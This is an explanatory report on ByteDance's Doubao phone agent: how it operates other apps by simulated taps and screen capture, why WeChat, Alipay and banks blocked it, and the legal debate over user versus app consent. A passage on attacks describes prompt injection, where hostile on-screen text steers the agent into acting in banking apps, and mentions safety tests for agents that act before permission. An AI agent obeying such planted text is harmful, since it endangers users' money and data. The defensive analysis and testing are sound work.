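# The blocking of ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant by WeChat, Alipay and Chinese banks

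## How the assistant operated other apps and what happened in December 2025

The Doubao phone assistant is an AI assistant from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that phone makers can build into a handset's operating system. It is a graphical user interface (GUI) agent, which means it operates apps by reading the screen and simulating taps, swipes and typing. It first went on sale on 1 December 2025 in the Nubia M153, an engineering prototype from a phone brand owned by the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps were logging them out, warning them or restricting them, and ByteDance began to withdraw functions.

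WeChat, owned by the internet company Tencent, is a messaging service that also handles payments, bookings and shopping. Alipay, the payment app of the e-commerce group Alibaba, also offers ride-hailing, social networking and many other services. In *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, Sacks (2026) compares these "superapps" to operating systems, because Chinese developers build services for WeChat or Alipay as American developers build for Windows. The superapps share little data with outsiders, so a phone that cannot run WeChat is close to useless for reaching people in China, and an assistant that cannot enter WeChat misses much of what its owner does each day. For example, if friends arrange a dinner over WeChat, an assistant that cannot read their messages lacks the details it needs to book the table.

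### A price comparison, step by step

ByteDance's launch video showed price comparisons between shopping apps, and Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) lists Taobao and its rival JD.com among the apps that the assistant operated in the video. An M153 owner who wanted a kettle, for example, could press a key on the side of the phone, or call the assistant aloud, and ask it to find the kettle in both apps and order the cheaper one.

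The assistant operates other apps in a loop. Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone* summarizes the fullest description of this process, a teardown by a Chinese video maker outside ByteDance. The phone creates a second, invisible screen with the same resolution as the real one, so the owner can keep using the phone. It takes an image of the hidden screen, about 250 kilobytes, and uploads it to ByteDance's cloud. A model there interprets the image, chooses the next step toward the goal and returns a command of about one kilobyte. The command specifies one of seven actions, including opening an app, tapping, swiping and entering text. The phone carries it out and sends another image three to five seconds after the previous one.

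For the kettle, the first command would open Taobao. The next image shows Taobao's home page, and the model responds with a command to tap the search box. Further commands enter the kettle's name, swipe through the results and tap a matching offer. Once the model has a price, it repeats these steps on JD.com. It then returns to the cheaper offer and opens the order page, where it stops. ByteDance has said that the assistant does not carry out payments or identity checks, so the owner takes over, checks the order and pays. If the task took twenty actions, it would last between 60 and 100 seconds and send about five megabytes of images to ByteDance.

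This works without any help from the two shopping apps because the model reads the same picture the owner would see. But it also means the phone sends out whatever appears on the hidden screen.

How much of the screen the assistant can capture is disputed. According to the teardown, it takes raw image data straight from the graphics processor's buffer and can capture even screens that apps have marked as protected, such as banking screens. ByteDance rejected claims of this kind on 13 December. It said the assistant uses Android's native screenshot interface, respects the "secure" mark that apps put on sensitive screens, and cannot capture a bank's security keyboard, according to a rough translation in GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025). ByteDance added that the assistant starts taking screenshots only on the user's instruction and that the cloud does not store them after the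 task ends.

The critics had named two permissions, READ_FRAME_BUFFER and CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, both of which exist in Android. The Android Open Source Project's *受限的屏幕读取*, a page on restricted screen reading, explains that since Android 10 only software with a special "signature" permission can capture the screen without asking the user each time. ZTE was able to give ByteDance such permissions. The documentation doesn't show whether the assistant on the M153 used them to read protected screens, and the teardown and ByteDance contradict each other on this.

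### Three routes into another company's app

Simulated touch is one of three ways an assistant on an Android phone can get something done in another company's app.

| Route | Who grants it | What the assistant can see | What it can do | Must the app's developer cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | The app's developer | The data that the developer chooses to return | The functions that the developer offers | Yes |
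| Accessibility service | The phone's owner, in the settings | The contents of the open window, and screenshots of unprotected windows | Taps, swipes and other gestures | No |
| INJECT_EVENTS | The phone's maker | Nothing by itself; screen capture needs a separate permission | Touches and keystrokes in any app | No |

By default, each Android app runs under its own identity and cannot normally read what another app has stored, according to *Define a custom app permission*, a page of Android's official documentation. An API is a channel that a developer deliberately provides for other software to use. Through one, an assistant could send a shopping app the kettle's name and get back a list of prices without using the screen. But many developers have not provided one. One common standard for connecting AI systems to other software is the Model Context Protocol. According to Sacks, the mapping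 app Gaode and ByteDance's own office suite, Feishu, have adopted it, but Meituan, a large booking and delivery platform, has not.

According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, accessibility services are only for helping people with disabilities use their phones, and they start only when the owner turns them on in the settings. Once running, a service can retrieve a window as a tree of elements, so software can find a button without recognizing it in a picture. Phone makers' assistants have treated these rules more loosely. Sacks cites a study of six phones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, which found AI agents using accessibility permissions to read private screen content and operate apps without notifying the user. Some phones switched the function off after the task, while others turned it on to hail a ride and left it on.

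ByteDance used Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission to operate other apps. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, by Lv, Li and Zheng, cites industry technicians as saying that the M153 gave the assistant this permission, and ByteDance confirmed that the permission is system-level. INJECT_EVENTS governs only input, such as taps, while the images that the assistant sends to the cloud depend on the screen-capture rules described above. The article, like much of the coverage, mistakenly says that INJECT_EVENTS also lets the assistant read the screen.

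Only a phone maker could have granted the INJECT_EVENTS permission. Developers sign each Android app with a private cryptographic key, and Android uses the matching certificate to recognize whose software it is. A copy of Android's source code in e Foundation's *Merge changes from topic "inject_key_events_permission" into main* gives INJECT_EVENTS the protection level "signature". Android grants permissions at that level to software that carries the same certificate as the component that defined them, in this case the Android platform itself. The manufacturer holds the platform's key for its own phones. According to Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist*, since Android 15 the manufacturer has also controlled a list of the signature permissions that may go to apps that carry the platform's certificate but sit outside the system image.

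So ByteDance could not have obtained INJECT_EVENTS by putting an app in a store, even if users had tapped "allow". Android's developers have also tightened the restriction over time. Apps could once inject touches into their own windows without the permission. A later change, preserved in OmniROM's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, ended that and left the ability with the system and the command shell that developers use for testing.

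Android does not ask the phone's owner to approve a signature permission. ByteDance says that users must authorize the assistant before it operates the phone, but ByteDance and ZTE built that step into their product, and Android would have let the assistant inject touches without it. The owner's consent was therefore separate from the permission Android granted, which matters to the later argument over whose consent counts.

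According to Caixin, most of the phone makers ByteDance approached declined to give it such deep access because they were concerned about competition and data security. ZTE, by contrast, gave ByteDance extensive access. A Chinese newspaper article, *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子”* (2025), notes that M153 owners signed in with a Doubao account instead of a ZTE one. It cites Qi Yingnan of the research firm Counterpoint, who said that ZTE developed the underlying operating system and ByteDance developed the layer that users interact with.

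### From the launch to the fall in resale prices

ByteDance released the assistant as a technical preview on Monday, 1 December. The M153 phone cost 3,499 yuan, about $493, and Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) described it as an engineering sample on sale in small quantities. ByteDance and ZTE meant the phone for developers and people in the industry, but it sold out immediately, and ZTE's shares rose by the exchange's daily limit.

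The trouble began on the evening of 2 December, when several of the first owners reported that WeChat had logged them out when the assistant operated it and that they could not get back in, according to Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025). WeChat showed them a message about an abnormal login environment.

Tencent replied that it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered existing security and risk controls, the automatic systems an app uses to detect and stop suspicious logins, devices or behavior. Tencent did not dispute the logouts, and its claim that it had added no measure against ByteDance is technically plausible. In the Android source code preserved by OmniROM, an injected touch normally carries the identifier of a virtual keyboard instead of the touchscreen's, so an app that already checked for scripted input could have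 reacted to the M153 without any new decision by Tencent. However, Tencent did not name the signal that triggered its controls, and users could not have told whether the rule was old or new. Caixin reported that Tencent appeared to be restricting access despite its denial.

ByteDance responded on 3 December by disabling the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. In a statement on the social network Weibo, it denied any hacking. It acknowledged that INJECT_EVENTS was a system-level permission but said the assistant needed the user's authorization before using it, would not carry out sensitive steps such as payment or identity verification, and did not store screen content in the cloud for training. Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, shared the statement and pointed readers to a privacy white paper that disclosed how the assistant used its permissions. Li also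 called the preview an exploratory product that was not for ordinary consumers, as 心月 reported for the news site Huanqiu.

By 4 December, the apps of the Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were showing pop-up warnings that required users to turn the assistant off before continuing. This was milder than WeChat's measure because it left the account alone and gave the owner a choice. It was also more targeted, since a request to close the assistant means the app had detected that kind of tool, while a general rule about odd behavior can trigger a logout. China Daily attributed the bank warnings to users' posts, and press reports included no confirmation from either bank.

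Reports conflict on whether Alibaba's apps blocked the phone's users or only its assistant. Wallstreetcn reported on 5 December that Taobao's risk controls were intercepting users who tried to log in or pay. A day later, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025), Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Idle Fish and the ticketing app Damai were reportedly blocking logins from the phone. But according to Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*, Chen Tang, a freelancer who owned an M153, told the *South China Morning Post* that owners could still log in by hand and that their accounts were restricted only if the assistant took control. Chen Tang also said the assistant could no longer operate Taobao, Alipay, the shopping app Pinduoduo or the food delivery app Ele.me.

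Both versions may be right for different users or different days. In Chen's version, the apps blocked the assistant but still served the customer, whereas in the other they blocked customers for owning the phone. Caixin also lists Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* among the apps that restricted or barred users, but doesn't say how. All of this is based on users' experience and press reports, and Alibaba had not publicly confirmed that it acted against the assistant.

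On Friday, 5 December, ByteDance announced its own limits on the assistant. It would restrict automated collection of points or rewards inside apps, further restrict the assistant in banking, online payment and other financial apps, and suspend it in certain competitive games to keep them fair. Reports differ on how strict the financial limit was. China Daily wrote of further limits, while Wallstreetcn wrote that the assistant would temporarily be unable to operate such apps at all. In the same statement, ByteDance argued against a one-size-fits-all refusal that would deny users their legitimate right to use AI, and said it would talk with all parties about clearer and more predictable rules.

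The three areas go beyond that week's complaints, as nobody had reported a bank loss or a rigged match. The business of apps that offer rewards or games depends on people doing the tapping, and an assistant working without a break could collect every coupon or play through every level. ByteDance still defended the user's wish to automate in general, but conceded that in some settings that wish is not enough to justify automation.

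Media outlets then reported that Chinese regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over cybersecurity, data security and possible competition issues. On 13 December, a source familiar with the matter called the reports untrue, according to TechNode. The source was unnamed, so the denial casts doubt on the reports but does not disprove them. Sacks, who visited Beijing shortly after the launch, heard from industry contacts that regulators were watching the phone in use before deciding whether and how to intervene.

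The M153's resale price kept rising for more than a week after the first app restrictions. By 5 December, when WeChat had been logging users out for three days, scalpers had pushed the price to nearly 7,000 yuan, twice the original. Pandaily's *Price Crash for Doubao AI Phone* (2025) reports that the price on resale platforms such as Dewu peaked at $907 on 11 December, then fell 25 percent to $681 by 14 December. Pandaily attributes the fall to the restrictions, naming WeChat, Alipay and the coffee chain Luckin. They can hardly be the whole explanation, since the price had kept climbing after the first of them. Scarcity and curiosity about a run of only 30,000 phones probably drove much of the earlier rise. Even after the fall, the M153 was reselling for about 40 percent more than ZTE had charged for it, although its assistant could no longer operate WeChat.

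## Why the apps and banks say they may refuse an automated operator

The companies that blocked the Doubao phone assistant in December 2025 gave little public explanation. Banks and analysts gave fuller reasons in October 2026, after more than 150 apps had used ByteDance's formal way for developers to refuse the assistant. ByteDance's most detailed reply is its privacy white paper from the first phone's launch. Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025) translates it into English and adds some praise. Phala works in confidential computing, a kind of hardware protection that ByteDance says it uses.

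### Authentication and liability

A bank has to know that an order to move money came from its customer. Passwords, fingerprints and device checks establish who opened the app, and the bank then largely treats any taps as the customer's. It can't safely assume that when an assistant can inject touches. According to Sacks, banks found it impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which left openings for fraud and hacking.

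Suppose 5,000 yuan leaves an account and the customer denies approving the transfer. The customer may have asked for it and now regret it, the assistant may have misunderstood, or a criminal may have been directing the assistant. The bank could see the same taps in all three cases, although a different party should arguably bear the loss in each.

A manager at a city commercial bank in eastern China told the news outlet China News Jingwei that unclear liability, the safety of funds and leaks of sensitive data were among the bank's reasons for refusing the assistant. Wang Pengbo, an analyst at the consultancy Botong, told the same outlet that banks lack a mature way to divide responsibility with an outside agent, and called refusal a rational form of risk control. The outlet's interviews appear in FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026).

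Some American banks have also restricted third-party agents. 郑 reports in *个人Agent，或将掀起新的存款保卫战* that Citi barred them from logging in to accounts or trading, but still allowed limited read-only access through approved data providers. JPMorgan Chase restricted them too, and Bank of America was studying who is responsible when an AI issues a payment order.

ByteDance's answer is that the assistant leaves payments and identity checks to the owner. In the white paper it also promises a second confirmation for six classes of high-risk action:

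- managing permissions and privacy
- financial operations and transactions
- control of the system and the device
- operations related to legal and compliance requirements
- high-risk operations that cannot be undone
- processing health and medical data

The confirmation step protects the customer better than it protects the bank. ByteDance describes it as a step between its assistant and the user, so in a dispute the bank would depend on ByteDance's account of what the user had approved. Leaving the payment to the user helps the bank more, because it can then run its usual checks on a person. But the user might still approve an order in which the assistant had entered the wrong payee.

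The banks' side of the argument overstates how hard it is to detect the assistant. Two banking apps had already detected it in December 2025. The bank manager also proposed an extra check with a human whenever a tap on a payment button is simulated, which would only work if the bank could recognize simulated taps. Even after detecting the agent, the bank would still not know what the customer had told it to do, and that may be the harder problem.

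### Attacks and mistakes

An AI agent reads its owner's request together with the contents of the screen, and it can mistake text on the screen for an instruction. Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. For example, a seller could plant a command in a product description that a human shopper would find odd but an assistant comparing prices might obey.

An assistant that works in every app weakens Android's isolation of apps from one another. Hostile text in a poorly moderated shopping app could cause the assistant to tap buttons in a well-defended banking app, and the bank would have no way to check that text. This is probably the best security argument for letting each app decide whether to allow the assistant, because the phone owner's consent doesn't make the other apps safer.

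*ActReal* (2026), a paper on detecting mobile automation, cites an analysis by Zou and colleagues of risks in the Doubao assistant's identity, external interfaces, reasoning and actions. It also cites a study that examined nine mobile agents and identified eleven classes of attack surface, or places where an attacker could try to interfere. The number of classes does not measure how often attacks succeed.

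ByteDance acknowledges the danger. Its white paper describes a cloud service that screens the models' inputs and outputs for prompt injection, actions that depart from the user's intent and leaks of sensitive information. ByteDance claims only that the service reduces these risks. The second confirmation can stop a transfer even after an attacker has manipulated the model. But if the model itself determines which actions are high-risk, the same attack could cause it to treat a transfer as harmless and skip the confirmation.

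An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. Liu Xingliang, head of the DCCI internet research institute, told China News Jingwei that an agent may misunderstand an instruction, pick the wrong button or have trouble when a page changes. People can usually redo a wrong tap, but often cannot reverse a transfer or a share trade in time.

Researchers at Tencent, which owns WeChat and so has a stake in the dispute, measured how often phone agents finish their work. In *PhoneHarness*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave several agents 124 Android tasks, which included changing settings, working within one app, using tools such as email and carrying information between apps. They verified the results themselves, for example by checking whether an email had reached the right person, instead of accepting the agent's report of success. Their own system passed 93 tasks (75 percent), and the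 best of the others passed about 62 percent. The others included ByteDance's Seed2.0-Pro model, but not the Doubao assistant as sold.

A failure rate of one in four would be unacceptable for bank transfers. However, most failures in such a test cost no money, and newer models will probably do better. The team also wrote 30 exploratory safety tasks, which sort actions into those an agent may complete, those it must confirm first and those it should never perform automatically. These tasks check whether the agent acted before it had permission, sent information to the wrong recipient or changed something after saying it would refuse. Outsiders could test ByteDance's promise of a second confirmation in the same way.

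### Privacy

A phone's owner can agree to send ByteDance pictures of her screen, but not on behalf of the other people whose words appear on it. A WeChat conversation includes messages from friends, relatives and colleagues, and an assistant that uses it to arrange a dinner has to upload their messages along with hers. The bank manager added that screen capture can pick up pop-up messages and background notifications unrelated to the task. The M153's hidden screen may keep some of those out, but it does not keep other people's messages from being uploaded when the task is to read a chat.

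In its white paper, ByteDance says it does not use sensitive user data to train its models. It also promises to encrypt data in transit and in storage, replace the user's account and device numbers with pseudonyms in some cloud requests, and mask details that identify the user. Most of these measures protect the phone's owner, but a screenshot of a chat can still show a friend's name. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the screenshot, but ByteDance's model still has to read it.

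ByteDance also promises to process some highly sensitive data only on the phone, and lists on-device models that recognize text, search the owner's data and interpret images and videos. But when the assistant operates an app, it uploads an image of the screen at each step. ByteDance's commitment to work "on-device first" applies to a separate feature called Global Memory, which remembers details such as how the owner likes her coffee. According to Sacks, Global Memory is off by default.

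The best-known evidence against these assurances is a video that spread on Chinese social media after the launch. As Sacks describes it, a user found a bank balance visible both on the Doubao phone and in a mirror of the phone on other devices where the user was logged in to Doubao. Other owners on the social network Little RedNote tried the same thing and could reach card balances, unpaid bills and digital-yuan wallets just as easily. The original video is no longer online, but a screen recording survives.

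If the recordings are genuine, financial information left the phone and reached a second device through the owner's Doubao account, almost certainly through ByteDance's servers. The recordings don't show that strangers could see the balance, that ByteDance trained a model on it, or that ByteDance kept the screen image. The second device might have shown a saved copy of the assistant's written answer, which would be consistent with ByteDance's statement that it does not store screenshots after a task. Even so, anyone who picked up the owner's tablet might have read a balance that the bank's app keeps behind a login.

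Owners can test whether the assistant asks before it makes a purchase, but they cannot see what ByteDance deletes from its servers or uses for training. At launch, they had to take the company's promises about deletion and training on trust. ByteDance wrote that it was still building remote attestation, which lets outsiders verify what software a server is running, and described this as long-term work. The independent teardown of the M153 could show what data the phone sent, but not what happened to it afterwards.

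Other phone makers' assistants also had broad access. The Nanfang study of six phones, which included interviews with manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars, found that the assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs, according to Sacks. Experts interviewed for the study said that notices and permission switches should in theory give users control, but the study found the situation in practice "rather chaotic".

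This makes the privacy worry more serious, but it makes privacy a weaker reason for treating ByteDance differently from everyone else. Tencent may not have singled out ByteDance, since WeChat users were reporting weeks before the M153 went on sale that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant from starting calls.

### Fairness and contract

A phone owner might reasonably risk her own money or data for convenience, but in a competitive game, automation harms other players, who have not agreed to it. 吕 (2026) explains in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* that such games have to guard against automated operation that conflicts with their rules on cheating, fair play and account security.

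Automated collection of rewards raises a similar problem. An app can afford to pay people a few cents for returning every day partly because many of them forget. If assistants collected the money automatically, the company would probably cut the reward for everyone, including people who have no assistant.

ByteDance largely accepted this argument with the limits it announced in December 2025, but the conflict continued. The second phone with the assistant, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026. ByteDance said some owners received warnings or were forced offline when they logged in to Tencent's *Honor of Kings*. ByteDance was discussing the problem with Tencent.

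Fairness to other players is a good reason to stop an assistant from playing a game, but a much weaker reason to lock out a person who plays by hand. Tencent could answer that it cannot reliably tell the two apart on a phone that can simulate touches. The fairness argument also has little bearing on most of what the assistant was built for, such as shopping, where finding a cheaper kettle does not cheat other shoppers.

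Tencent can also cite its terms. According to 吕, Tencent's games division forbids using unauthorized third-party software, plug-ins or systems with its games and related services. The word "systems" seems broad enough to cover an assistant built into a phone's operating system. On this view, the phone's owner can share only the access she has, and the account she accepted did not include the right to let other software operate it.

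ByteDance usually replies that the user has authorized the assistant, but giving that authorization may itself break the agreement. The agreement is between Tencent and the player, though, so it supports action against the player's account more directly than action against ByteDance. Tencent also wrote this rule for its own services, so the rule doesn't settle whether a company that so many people depend on should be free to impose it.

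### The finance sector's rules

Financial institutions have begun to turn their objections into common rules. Sacks reports that a financial technology alliance responded to the controversy by publishing recommendations, with preliminary guidelines on data processing and case studies of how institutions were building and integrating agents. On 24 August 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a more detailed self-regulatory pact on payments by AI agents. The pact has eight chapters and 34 articles, according to Caixin, and the association drew it up under the central bank's guidance.

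The pact calls on members to explore a "know your agent" (KYA) system, modeled on the "know your customer" checks banks use to verify clients. *严防越权支付行为，探索建立KYA机制！智能体支付应用自律公约正式出台* (张, 2026) reports that members should sort agents into high, medium and low risk. They should also examine where an agent's model comes from, how the agent identifies itself, what permissions it has, which interfaces it calls and how it behaves.

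Members must also sign a clear authorization agreement with the customer, verify the customer's identity and intention, and use measures such as transaction limits to prevent excessive transfers. The association wants them to explore keeping tamper-proof records of the user's authorization, the model's decision, the payment order and the risk checks. In the dispute over 5,000 yuan, such records could show whether the customer had asked for the transfer, the assistant had misunderstood or someone else had intervened.

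But a bank could not assemble all of that evidence alone. The developer would hold the record of the assistant's decision, and the bank cannot tell from simulated taps which agent made them or what the customer asked for. KYA therefore suits an agent that identifies itself through an agreed interface much better than one that operates the screen without the bank's cooperation.

The pact also gives banks a reason to be cautious, because it makes whoever provides the payment service primarily responsible for the safety of accounts, transactions, funds and information. A bank that let in an agent it could not inspect would accept responsibility for that agent's mistakes. Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026) reports that members may still introduce agents that start payments themselves if they first notify the association, test the agents, and arrange human support and a fallback. Members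 must not use exclusive deals or forced bundling to limit users' choices.

The pact is self-regulation, not law, and covers only the association's members that take part in agent payments. Four days after the pact's release, Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026) reported that the central bank was urging the sector to adopt unified rules and standards for AI agents to reduce risks and keep the market from fragmenting.

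In late October, the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance and 15 institutions launched a joint initiative that addresses assistants like Doubao's more directly. According to 第一财经's *北京金融科技产业联盟联合15家机构发起倡议* (2026), it rules out screen reading, simulated taps and automated control in a financial app unless the institution has explicitly authorized them. Software that takes screenshots or recordings must also follow the app's security policy and must not bypass or weaken its protections. The signatories included the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and Alibaba Cloud, as well as Huawei, which makes phones with its own AI assistant.

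## Why ByteDance's defenders say the user's permission is enough

The initiative that the banks joined in October 2026 is based on what Chinese lawyers call dual authorization, the principle that an agent needs permission from both the user and the app it operates. Some Chinese legal scholars had disputed that principle in September, around the time the second phone went on sale. They argued that the assistant is a tool, so its taps count as its owner's, and an app that has already given the owner access doesn't need to approve the assistant separately.

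### The assistant as the user's tool

*AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a legal essay from 第一财经, makes the case with a traveler who tells an assistant to find flights from Beijing to Hangzhou for the next morning and book a window seat. Nobody would object if the traveler pressed the search button by hand, but under dual authorization, an assistant that pressed it for the traveler, in the traveler's own account, would break the law unless the app had also agreed. No assistant's maker could negotiate with thousands of apps one at a time, and some of those apps belong to its competitors, who would then decide whether the assistant could enter the market.

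The essay's legal basis is the Civil Code's rule on agency. When an agent acts in someone's name and within the authority that person gave, the act binds that person. The essay uses the rule only as an analogy, because software has no legal personality.

*豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (闫, 2026) quotes five scholars who conclude that the user's permission is enough. Ge Jiangqiu, an associate professor of law at Fudan University, argues that an agent only assists the user or carries out the user's wishes, so the legal effects should fall on the user whatever technique the agent uses. Huang Yinxu of Renmin University considers permission given through the phone's system settings legally sufficient, provided the agent has carried out the instruction accurately. Shi Daxiao, also at Fudan, calls the agent a person's "digital double" and denies that it is a third party. Wu Peicheng of Zhejiang University argues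 that requiring a second permission would get in the way of everyday use and raise the industry's costs.

Attributing an act to the customer settles who is responsible for it, but doesn't oblige the other side to accept it. If a customer sends a friend to the bank with a signed authority, the bank may still insist on seeing the customer. Huang's condition also leaves out the hardest case, a dispute like the one over 5,000 yuan, where the parties can't agree whether the assistant followed its instructions. If every tap counts as the customer's own, she would seem to bear the loss when the assistant misreads a screen, unless she can recover the money from ByteDance, and few people who turn on a phone assistant expect to bear that loss.

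Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, notes that the Personal Information Protection Law lets people move their data from one app to another. Zhai concludes that an assistant working across apps is expressing its user's will, so it doesn't need the other app's permission, and platforms should not turn that permission into a barrier. The essay from 第一财经 adds that Article 13 of the same law puts the individual's consent first among the grounds for processing personal information. It argues that requiring the platform's consent too would give platforms a veto that is not in the text.

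The argument from users' right to move their data works well for a person's own order history but less well for a WeChat chat, which also holds friends' messages. A right to move data also does little to establish a right to have an assistant press buttons in an app.

Consumer choice is a better argument for shopping. At a Fudan seminar reported in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (宁, 2026), Qu Ran of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences argued that a consumer's right to choose covers comparing and checking goods as well as buying them. On this view, people should not lose the right to choose who helps them with that work just because the helper is an AI. Someone looking for a cheaper kettle, for example, would be entitled to have an assistant compare prices at two shops.

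The scholars also have to explain why Chinese courts did require two permissions in some cases. According to the essay, judges developed that rule in individual unfair competition disputes, before any statute dealt with the problem, to correct harm that one company had already done to another. The scholars argue that such a rule makes a poor entry requirement for everyone. A 2025 amendment to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or evading or breaking technical controls, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The scholars interpret this as a decision by lawmakers to police conduct rather than require permission in advance.

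That reading helps ByteDance only while the assistant operates openly. If ByteDance disguised simulated touches to get past an app's detection, it would arguably be evading a technical control. Chi Cheng, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, told the seminar that courts should not assume that every workaround is illegal or that everything a user wants is legitimate. Chi wants them to weigh the benefit to users, whether gentler technical solutions are available, and the effect on competition.

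### Exceptions for payments and other high-risk acts

The speakers at Fudan broadly agreed that an app should not demand a second permission for everyday tasks, but they accepted an extra safeguard for payments and other sensitive matters. Chi proposed letting the agent book tickets and search for information. If a task involved disposing of assets or was tied to the user's identity, the user would either do it personally or confirm each step, and the agent's maker would keep complete logs. ByteDance already leaves payments to the phone's owner.

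The scope of the exceptions is less clear. Bao Dingyurui of Renmin University suggested treating what an agent communicates on instruction as the user's own declaration, with possible exceptions for public safety and for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang, a law professor at Fudan, replied that people differ widely over what counts as major, and that a vague exception would make transactions less secure. A 300-yuan order that is trivial to one user may be another's food budget for a week. The proposal would also have to specify what happens to an order covered by an exception, for example whether it is void or only needs confirming.

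Neither 宁 nor 闫 quotes anyone who defends dual authorization for ordinary tasks. Their articles therefore give the strongest version of the argument, but they are poor evidence of how opinion is split among Chinese lawyers as a whole.

### Advertising, dominance and "malicious incompatibility"

Apps that sell advertising lose viewers when an assistant does the shopping. *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗* (Canti, 2026) lists the opening advertisement, search box, recommendations, product lists and promotional pages that a shopper normally passes on the way to a purchase. The Doubao assistant may still load many of these, but on a hidden screen where nobody sees them. Alibaba's customer management revenue, which comes largely from merchants trying to reach shoppers, was 343.9 billion yuan in its 2025 financial year. The figure includes some platform services, so it overstates the advertising at risk. A run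 of 30,000 phones could hardly have reduced this revenue, but an assistant on every phone could.

The essay from 第一财经 defends even an assistant that watches advertisements on its owner's instruction, because the advertisement plays and the platform charges for it as usual, much as when a person starts one and leaves to get a glass of water. Advertisers would probably disagree, since they can tolerate some viewers leaving the room but have no reason to pay for an audience of software. The essay does treat invented instructions and faked clicks as fraud.

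Losing income does not give a company a legal right to block a rival. Zhai sees two ways to challenge such a block, one of which is the Anti-Monopoly Law. Zhai argues that some superapps resemble essential facilities, services that other businesses need and cannot realistically build for themselves. A dominant company that turns away outside agents without a good reason risks being found to have abused its position.

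Whoever brings the case must first define a market and prove that the company dominates it. Jiang Guoqiang, a Shanghai lawyer who also spoke at Fudan, said China sets a relatively high bar for this proof. Dominance is easier to prove for WeChat, which has no close substitute for reaching people in China, than for Taobao, which competes with JD.com and Pinduoduo. If the relevant market is phone assistants, the phone makers are much bigger than Tencent. Caixin cites an estimate from the research firm QuestMobile that the assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users in September 2025.

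Zhai's other route is the ban on "malicious incompatibility" in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which covers a business that deliberately stops another's lawful product from working with its own. This route does not require proof of dominance, but it depends on motive, and an app's operator can cite the security reasons already described. Jiang would judge the real motive by asking whether the restriction is proportionate and whether the operator treats outside agents the same as its own. Both laws also apply only after a refusal has caused harm, so Zhai suggested that the industry agree on some rules beforehand.

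Jiang pointed to the European Union's Digital Markets Act as a model because it imposes duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms without a new dispute over whether they are dominant, and because those duties include giving outside AI tools free access on the same terms as the platform's own. In a separate competition case, the European Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp.

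### Is security a pretext?

Jiang and Mei Zhen, the chief legal officer of the software company Fadada, both told the seminar that commercial interest is the most realistic explanation for the blocking and that security is often just the stated reason. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, had said much the same in December 2025. Sacks quotes Sang as saying that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake".

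Tencent's history offers some support for the claim that its privacy objections are a pretext. In 2017, according to Caixin, it reported Huawei to regulators over the Honor Magic, a phone that suggested restaurants based on its owner's WeChat conversations. Tencent said this violated privacy. In 2020 it cited privacy again when it blocked links from Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, two office apps that compete with its own. The Huawei complaint is weak evidence of a pretext, since the privacy risk was real and Tencent raised it eight years before ByteDance sold a phone. The blocked links are stronger evidence, because a link to a document doesn't read anyone's chats or tap any buttons.

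Tencent and Alibaba have also built their own agents. Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and its travel app Fliggy in January 2026. In June, WeChat began opening its mini-programs, the small apps that run inside it, to AI, and the first testers included JD.com, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi, as 符 reports in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026).

The best example for ByteDance's defenders is Alipay's own agent, A Bao. 张颖 (2026) explains in *阿宝、小微和豆包* that A Bao uses a formal interface where a merchant has built one. Otherwise, it reads the merchant's mini-program from the screen and simulates taps, as the Doubao assistant does. Once a user switches to the AI version of Alipay, A Bao has permission by default to use every mini-program, and users who object must turn off permissions one by one in the settings. Payments and medical insurance still need separate confirmation.

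So Alibaba evidently does not consider screen reading and simulated taps unsafe in themselves. It can reply that A Bao works inside Alipay, where Alibaba runs the risk controls and knows which agent is acting. That is a real difference, but these safeguards protect Alibaba better than they protect a merchant who never chose to admit an agent.

WeChat has been more consistent. Its agent, Xiaowei, needs permission from the developer and then the user before it can use a mini-program, and it does not post to a user's social feed or send mass messages. Tencent is also working with Huawei, Xiaomi, Honor, Oppo and Vivo on a way for a phone's assistant to pass a request to WeChat, which then sends the message or starts the call itself. Alipay has a similar arrangement with StepFun, a Chinese AI company whose phone assistant hands tasks to A Bao. These deals show that Tencent and Alibaba will admit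 outside assistants if the two companies keep control of the final step. A concern for security and a wish to choose which competitors get in would explain the deals equally well.

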